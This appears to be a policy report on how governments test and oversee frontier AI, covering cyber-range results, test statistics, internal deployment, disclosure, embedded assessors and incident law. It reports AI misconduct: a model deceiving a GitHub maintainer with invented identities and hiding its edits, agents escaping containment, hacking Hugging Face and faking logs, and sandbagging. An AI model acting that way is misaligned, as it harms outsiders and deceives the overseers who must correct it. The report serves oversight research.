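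The small differences in the first column prove little. If two models each had a true success rate of 45%, they would differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time. The newer Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had solved it before.

Zero Energy is a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers of the earlier ranges left a weak route for models to find, but UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

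With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models solved it in every run they completed. (An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.) GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At these prices, money would hardly limit an attacker who had the model without its safeguards. Both models also devised and tested their own ideas and built tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

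Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limitations of the test. A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended, so they started much like an attacker who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. The institute plans separate tests of breaking into a network and moving around inside it.

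The most important omission was a security team. Zero Energy had automatic defences, but nobody watched for the intruder or tried to remove it. The earlier ranges also lacked most defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of catching an attacker at each of 32 steps, a model that would otherwise always succeed would succeed only 19% of the time (0.95^32). With a 1% chance, it would succeed 72% of the time.

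The results therefore support the warning that the strongest models can take over a well-built network if they already have a foothold and nobody is watching, much like the situation at a small hospital on a Sunday night. The results are less informative about a bank with analysts on duty, though an attacker who fails at one bank can try another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, also found limits. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top category, "Elite".

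### How much a failed test proves

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures look reassuring, but a run of failures proves less than people tend to assume. If a model's true success rate is *p* and its runs are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 10 runs the bound is about 26%, and for 100 runs it is about 3%. A model that failed ten times out of ten could still succeed one time in four. At either bound, an attacker who made as many attempts as the testers would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. To rule out a success, testers need to run the model many more times than an attacker could. By the same arithmetic, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs put its success rate on Zero Energy above about 78%.

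These bounds account only for chance, and they apply to the model with the instructions, tools and budget it had in the test. A model might succeed 1% of the time with poor tools and 40% with good ones, and a hundred failures with the poor tools would not reveal the higher rate. In 2026 UK AISI reported that raising the limit on computing power per task changed both the capability it measured and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

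People outside government keep improving the tools used with a model after its release. On one public set of software tasks in late 2024, the best outside tools raised the success rate by almost 40% over a basic set-up. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore needs a date for retesting, even if the model stays the same.

Testers can learn more from a failure if they know where it happened. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers on the Cooling Tower range and never reached the industrial equipment, so testers learned nothing about its skill with that equipment. Starting some runs further along would have shown whether it could do the later steps. UK AISI has tested flags separately in this way on another range.

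### Short deadlines, old tasks and models that recognise tests

UK AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A test this short can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that a model is safe. Four days were enough in this case because the model succeeded. If it had failed, the institute would not have had time to repeat the two weeks of work that once raised a model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. With a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, testers could have fitted in only two runs of median length, one after the other, so if they had found a fault halfway through, they could barely have started again.

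Tasks also go out of date. Once the best models regularly solve The Last Ones, testers can no longer use it to tell which of them is stronger, and UK AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy. Replacements take time to prepare. Zero Energy took five months, and if models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as in the earlier example, they grow by a factor of 2.6 in that time. Testers therefore have to build tasks for models that do not exist yet, and accept that most current models will fail them at first.

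A model may also recognise that it is in a test. It might then behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models up to October 2025 could sandbag when told to, but UK AISI had not detected any doing so unprompted. In April 2026, the institute reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out which organisation was running it.

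If a model recognises that it is being tested, its failures and good behaviour are less reliable evidence, because it might act differently in real use. Repeating the test does not remove this doubt if the model recognises it every time. But a model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

### The test that reached real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models open access to the internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, a model used that access to act against real people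 or organisations.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The model also sent people messages and files, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent.

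Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and investigators found no resulting harm. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, and in several cases it failed only because a person was paying attention.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that the institute counted, in 9 of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, partly because the filters were off and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

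The testers had left the connection to the outside open, so no model had to break out of its isolated environment. They had accepted that risk with weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. They also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and mistakes in some instructions led models to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Those mistakes explain only part of the behaviour, since in some runs the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly and attacked anyway.

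Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat this behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

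Newer models generally behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. In September, however, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

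UK AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Several requirements for a government test follow from the incident:

- The network stays closed unless someone justifies a particular connection. Testers can copy the necessary tools onto a local server beforehand. This makes the test less realistic, but the Astra models solved Zero Energy without the internet.
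- Monitoring software watches each run as it happens and can block an action. In July, the alert came from general security monitoring, after the model had already contacted outsiders.
- A person solves the task by the intended route before any model tries it, and the instructions state what is off limits.
- Each run starts clean, with no accounts, files or messages from earlier ones. This protects the statistics as well as the public.
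- Someone with the authority to stop every run is on duty for as long as any model is working. At a median of 15 hours, many runs will continue overnight.
- Staff know in advance whom to contact if something escapes. UK AISI had to notify GitHub, the users its agents had approached and other affected parties.
- Testers review all these permissions for each new model, because a connection that was harmless with last year's model may not be with this one.

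## Learning about unreleased models and automated AI research

Government testers usually get a model because its developer is about to sell it. They may never see a model that a company keeps for its own engineers, and they see a model late if the company uses it for months before selling it. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development.

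They count any model that does "privileged" tasks as internally deployed, whether or not the company also sells it. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining the systems on which the company builds its models. This definition suits a monitoring body because the same model can do more damage inside its developer than outside. Bad code written for a customer harms that customer, but a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) working on its developer's own systems could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt its successor's training data.

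### Why automated research matters

AI research automation is the share of a developer's research and engineering that AI systems do. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring an "intelligence explosion". Some observers see today's use of AI in research as an early stage of that process, while others see the systems as fairly ordinary tools in work that people still direct.

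A company might normally need 12 months to develop a successor to its best model. If that model doubles the pace of research, and each successor doubles it again, the next three generations would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the company released none of them, its best internal model would be three generations ahead of its released one after ten and a half months, and an official who watched only products would have noticed no change.

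Sceptics argue that the tasks AI can't speed up limit the overall gain. If AI can speed up only 60% of 12 months of work, the other 40% still takes 4.8 months, so even an infinitely fast model could make research only 2.5 times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* names hard-to-automate tasks and limited computing power as possible bottlenecks. Outsiders do not know how much of the work AI can't speed up, and the best evidence is inside the companies.

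Officials also can't count on physical signs of progress. *The Closing Window* observes that a model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. Once a company has a model that can do research, it can therefore make progress without building a large new cluster that outsiders could notice.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that faster AI research could bring forward defences as well as weapons, and free researchers to spend more time checking results. But safety is harder to measure than capability, so safety research may also be harder to automate. They suggest watching the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. This gap can widen even if staff work as hard as before, because AI agents produce more code and experiments to check.

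### What a developer could disclose

California and New York already require summaries of the risks from internal use but don't specify what the summaries must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of content.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | What officials would learn | Main risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on public benchmarks for AI research; their share of the company's in-house AI use; any large lead over public models | How fast the company is advancing, and in which dangerous areas | Competitors learn of plans, such as a new training run, and may speed up their own |
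| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; how much of the change to the training process an expert reviews, and by what method | How serious an internal accident could become | Competitors learn working methods; high autonomy attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; test results on misaligned behaviour and on how easily people can monitor the model | Whether the protections match the danger | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the protections |
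| Governance | Forbidden uses; staff rules and reporting channels; behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Whether the company manages the risk responsibly, and how few people control the model | Weak procedures become known, and competitors cite them to excuse their own |

Most of these risks depend on who reads the answers. A company could publish a summary and give the details to a regulator or a trusted evaluator. It could report its compute as a relative change instead of a number of chips, or name a model's family after a short delay. Describing how it trains a model to behave well poses little danger, but the design of the software that monitors for misbehaviour should stay confidential.

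Outside scrutiny of such details can benefit the company. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which the company could then fix. Even with confidentiality, though, a company may hold back because it fears what the regulator will think.

Charnock and colleagues would start a shorter list with four items: the behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what protections it has, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The company also needs to report how many changes go unreviewed. If it makes 100 changes a month and experts review 90%, 10 go unreviewed. If agents raise the total to 300 and experts review only 30%, 210 go unreviewed.

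One proposal would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. It favors a separate report over a section in the document that accompanies a new product, because much internal research never leads to a particular product. "Significantly" still needs a definition. One option is to require a new report whenever a change undermines the company's earlier written argument that its use of the model is safe.

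Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't confirm such a report without access to the company. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since the reports leave a written record. That seems optimistic for a model that nobody outside the developer has seen, because a false statement about it could go undiscovered for years.

### The American proposals

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). At the time, Jay Clayton's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

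Americans for Responsible Innovation had published a detailed design for such a duty in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The design borrows from the rules for publicly traded companies, which report to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter and file a separate notice after certain important events. A developer would report on its research automation every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The duty would apply to companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

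The August design is narrower than Charnock and colleagues' list but would require firmer evidence. Companies would mainly report figures an auditor can check, such as the proportion of compute used for autonomous work. Their own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours their agents replaced, would only supplement these figures. In each filing, companies would also report what proportion of the agents' output people examined, and whether reviewers had the time and information to judge it and could intervene before the company used it.

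The biggest difference is that the federal government would receive the filings in confidence by law, whereas Charnock and colleagues would, for now, let companies decide what to publish and what to share privately. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This protects candid companies, although a filing could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting. The four-day deadline is much more useful than a quarterly one if research is accelerating, but its usefulness depends on how well regulators define a "material" change.

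Other proposals would have the government do some of the measuring. OpenAI's federal blueprint would have the Commerce Department's testing centre measure recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors), according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A bipartisan House bill would have NIST track how well models can do AI research on their own, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026). Government tests would provide comparable results on what models can do, but measuring how much work the models actually do requires company records.

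### Four ways to measure automation

Chan and colleagues describe 14 possible measures and recommend using several together, because each can mislead on its own.

Agents' compute use is among the easiest measures to audit, since companies can take it from their logs. In September, OpenAI's research organisation recorded 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents had worked less than the staff. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that 3.1 times as much labour need not mean 3.1 times as much research. The total also includes time agents spend repeating the same mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher had reached a record in August, but the company's available compute had also grown substantially, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from agents.

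Staff time saved is closer to what officials want to know, but people estimate it badly. Anthropic has estimated that Claude Mythos Preview makes its staff four times as productive on average. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since, but better tools do not make people better at estimating. A company could instead measure the gain by randomly assigning similar tasks to people alone, agents alone and mixed teams. This costs more than a survey, and surveys are still useful for comparing teams. A government should know if the staff who build models report much larger gains than the staff who make them safe.

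Algorithmic gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a company reaches last year's score with half the operations, its methods have become twice as efficient. Measuring these gains tracks progress directly. *The Closing Window* cites published estimates of the normal pace that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so an outsider could easily miss a doubling of that pace. A company with its own training records could detect it much sooner, but only after the acceleration had begun, and the measurement would not show whether agents had caused it.

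The most intuitive measure is the share of research tasks that agents complete unaided, and OpenAI has published the best-known example. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

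This is good evidence that agents became much more useful to OpenAI in seven months. It is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because the average depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers gave agents only those two kinds of work, the same model would complete 38.5% of tasks when monitoring made up a quarter of them and 52% when it made up half. Statisticians who measure inflation handle a similar problem by pricing a fixed basket of goods. A government could ask each developer for results on a fixed set of research tasks, and add new ones as agents master the old ones.

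The figure also doesn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. If all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks and only staff time limited it, agents that did 46% of it would make the same staff about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). If such tasks were half the work and agents did none of the rest, the staff would be only 1.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.77). Checking the agents' work would reduce these speedups, while running experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for would increase them. In September, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

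The number is also hard to compare with another company's. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that AI "leads" more than a quarter of the company's research and development. Leading a project is different from finishing a task, so an official cannot conclude from the two figures that OpenAI's research is more automated than Anthropic's.

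None of these figures shows whether anyone can still catch an agent's mistakes. Two measures that Chan and colleagues suggest for confidential reporting to governments would help: how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. They also suggest reporting how the company divides its compute between activities and what share of research spending goes to compute. Officials should worry more if AI is making more of the important decisions and reviewers are also finding more defects in its work than if only one of these is happening.

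### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access close to an employee's, who can read internal discussions, question engineers and compare a company's report with its records. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in the summer of 2026 for independent evaluators inside frontier companies. METR had already gained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment of their risks.

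In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared these staff to resident bank examiners. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The comparison with bank examiners is useful mainly because it shows how these evaluators differ from official inspectors.

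| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI | US nuclear resident inspectors | US resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A nonprofit | The four organisations | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal bank regulators |
| Access | Close to an employee's, by agreement | Within a scope agreed with each | The plant and its records, by law | The bank's books and staff, by law |
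| Company's power over the report | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Can dispute findings | Can dispute findings |
| Who learns the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions and any delay | The regulator and, for most findings, the public | The regulator and the bank, usually in confidence |
| Power to compel changes | None | None | The regulator has it | The regulator has it |

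Even a narrow power to redact can matter a lot, as it did in METR's October assessment of research at Anthropic, described earlier. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, but if each of the four organisations examines only its agreed part of the company, they could all miss a problem that spans two parts.

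Inspectors with legal authority can still miss serious problems or fail to get them fixed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over years while federal inspectors worked at the site. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, examiners had found serious weaknesses, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Assessors therefore need to know where to look, and someone with authority needs to act on what they find.

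*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government place its own auditors inside AI companies whose systems affect national security, modelled on practice in the nuclear industry. In its hypothetical scenario, one generation of a company's AI makes research two to three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. Competition drives the company to let the new system do much of the research, though its safety staff are unsure they can contain it. An auditor inside the company could see this happening well before there was a product to test.

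Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes combining government tests of the models with a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Tests can show that a company did nothing after its model crossed a danger threshold, and examiners can find out if the company never ran the test.

### Who hears from the assessor

If an assessor reports only to the company, a government learns little beyond the assessor's existence unless the company shares the findings. The auditors promised under the White House Accord have this limitation. The assessment may still make the company safer, but officials cannot use findings they have not seen to warn others, such as hospitals.

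A public report is much better. It gives officials the judgment of someone who has been inside the company, and no ministry can bury it. But competitors and foreign governments see it at the same time, and the company may have removed parts of it. It can also arrive too late. Suppose an assessor discovers on 1 March that an internal model can break into a common hospital system. If writing the report takes a month and the company obtains a 30-day delay, officials read it on 1 May. In the earlier example, officials had to receive, check and pass on such a finding within 30 days for hospitals to replace the system in time.

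An agreement could fix this by letting assessors tell a named official about an imminent danger immediately and without redactions. The August blueprint would require government examiners to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that existing rules do not address. Employees may speak less freely to someone who can alert the government, but limiting these alerts to a few serious dangers, listed in advance, would keep most conversations confidential. Officials should also be able to question the assessor after a report appears, because a finding such as "the company's research has accelerated" is of little use unless they know by how much and on what evidence.

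### Trade secrets, security and capture

Companies have good reason to guard information about their internal research. A sudden shift in how a company uses its compute could reveal a new training run months before the model's release. Charnock and colleagues worry that if such a shift became public, competitors might automate their own research faster. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that openness could instead slow progress, because companies would gain less by paying to develop internal models first if competitors could use them too.

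The two arguments are compatible, because a developer that knows a competitor is ahead has a reason to hurry, while one that can use the competitor's model has a reason to wait. Governments do not need to settle the matter to be informed, since developers could report the shift in confidential filings that competitors would not see. Governments could then publish industry totals, though with only a handful of frontier developers, a total may reveal a good deal about the largest.

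The security objection is harder to dismiss. A government file describing how several companies monitor their models would be valuable to a spy, and each additional assessor adds an account that could be compromised. The companies have security weaknesses too. Hashim and colleagues report that in September 2026, security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. The sensible response is to move less information. An inspector can read the most sensitive records on the company's premises and take away only a conclusion, and a company can state in a filing that its monitoring system passed a test without explaining how the system works.

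Capture means that an overseer comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees, usually without being bribed. An assessor who works beside the same engineers for two years may come to share their view of what is normal, and may hope for a job at the company. When access depends on the company's consent, the assessor's employer also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Government inspectors have more secure access but face much the same social pressures and offers of better-paid work.

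Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes rotating examiners, restricting job moves between examiners and the companies they examine, and routing companies' fees for private examiners through a fund that the regulator controls. Rotation loses knowledge, because a new examiner needs months to learn how a company works, and at the pace of change in 2026 the company may be quite different by then. Replacing only part of the team at a time would preserve some of that knowledge. A government could also have a second team repeat a sample of the first team's work, to help catch both honest mistakes and excessive sympathy toward the company.

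## Collecting incident reports and staff disclosures

Government testers and assessors mostly find the problems they look for. Officials hear about other failures only if they get a report from the developer, the victim, or an employee who thinks the developer has said too little.

### How an incident system works

Suppose an AI agent in a company's internal test reaches the internet and alters files on a hospital's server, and an engineer notices the next morning. The health ministry will hear of it in time only if the government has already made several arrangements.

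Narrow definitions of an incident cover only harm that has happened, while wider ones include near misses. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI events, classifies the intrusion as an "incident" because it compromised a real company's systems. The monitor's other label, "hazard", is for events that could have led to harm.

The rules also need to specify when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts. It could start with an engineer's first suspicion or with the company's formal conclusion three weeks later. The office that receives the reports needs someone on duty at all hours to sort them by urgency, so that an affected hospital gets a call the same day and a harmless fault waits until Monday.

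The first report of an incident will usually contain little detail. Officials have to ask the company for logs, corrections and eventually a cause, and then tell other developers what to fix without naming the company. Companies have little reason to write careful reports if they never get anything in return.

In California, Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, runs the confidential channel for incident reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, Cal OES will also produce a summary report.

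### Three legal definitions

The California Legislature defined a "critical safety incident" in SB 53, and New York largely copied the definition. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and the Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories.

| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Substantially the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
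| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

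California's definition depends heavily on injury. If a spy copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the theft heading unless the theft led to someone's death or injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Only the deception heading requires no victim, and a company's lawyers could dispute both of its conditions.

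The European definition is also based on harm, but it covers a wider range of harms. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Organisations can report incidents late even when they face a deadline. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare system. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, the agency sent the privacy regulator 165 data breach notices, 117 of them at least 50 days after it learned of the breach.

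### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some safeguards off, when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were looking for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI later published and its accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

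| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads to the same test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Security responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | Responders and their leaders, who do not grasp the significance of the message board |
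| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | – |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and informs Hugging Face | Both companies |
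| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Hugging Face therefore noticed the intrusion first. In its initial statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' teams connected. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. This conflicts with OpenAI's report, in which its own alert came first and it then contacted Hugging Face.

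It is less clear when any government learned of the incident. OpenAI's published timeline of technical events does not include notifying any authority. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no date.

California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack to them. Mission Local reported that an emergency office official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured. KQED also says that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this reason is weaker, because the exclusion applies only to the law's deception category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking. According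 to Mission Local, an independent report found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state could have argued that this was deception to evade monitoring, though it would also have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's law was not yet in force, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers an internal test.

Widening the definition would have helped only if California's 15-day reporting period had also started early. If it had started with the team's observation in late May, OpenAI would have had to report by mid-June, almost four weeks before the intrusion. If it had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the public announcement. The May events hurt nobody, so a law would have to cover near misses to require the earlier report.

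OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Its new rules set out who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. But outsiders have not fully checked the company's account of who knew what. The research groups METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or fixed the problems. Fortune (2026) reports that they reviewed the period from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local reports 26 June to 13 July, and neither period includes May.

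California has since sought the missing information through other laws. Its attorney general opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that every major AI lab faced the same problem. If the figure is right, California learned of dozens of incidents only because one of them had made the news, even though it had an incident law.

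OpenAI itself has asked for a stronger law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

### The Australian health portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public files from a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) said this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

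The government's emails and texts, tabled in parliament in November, show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs.
- The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
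- Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

Senior officials therefore learned of the event about three months after it happened. OpenAI accounted for most of the delay, but the nine days within government would have been far too long if the agent had still been active.

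No AI-specific Australian law required OpenAI to report the incident, and the government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Australia's general data breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach, but only if serious harm is likely. OpenAI says no personal information was involved. California's law would not have applied either, because nobody was hurt.

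It is disputed whether an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found from archived copies of the website that the agent may simply have gone where the site directed it. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. A reporting law should require companies to preserve such logs, because whether access was "unauthorised" can depend on details that a summary leaves out.

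### Confidential reporting in aviation

No law required the OpenAI team that saw the odd behaviour in May to tell anyone outside the company. American aviation has spent fifty years persuading people in a similar position to submit written reports.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports instead.

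A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a form. Specialists read it, sometimes call the pilot with questions, and remove the name and other identifying details. They alert the FAA or an airport to urgent hazards and put the anonymous account in a public database. The pilot gets a stamped strip as proof of filing.

That strip is valuable because, if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation but will not fine a pilot who reported it within ten days or suspend their licence. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no violations in the previous five years. Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential and give no immunity. People report because the recipient cannot punish them, the report protects them, and they can see that others learn from it.

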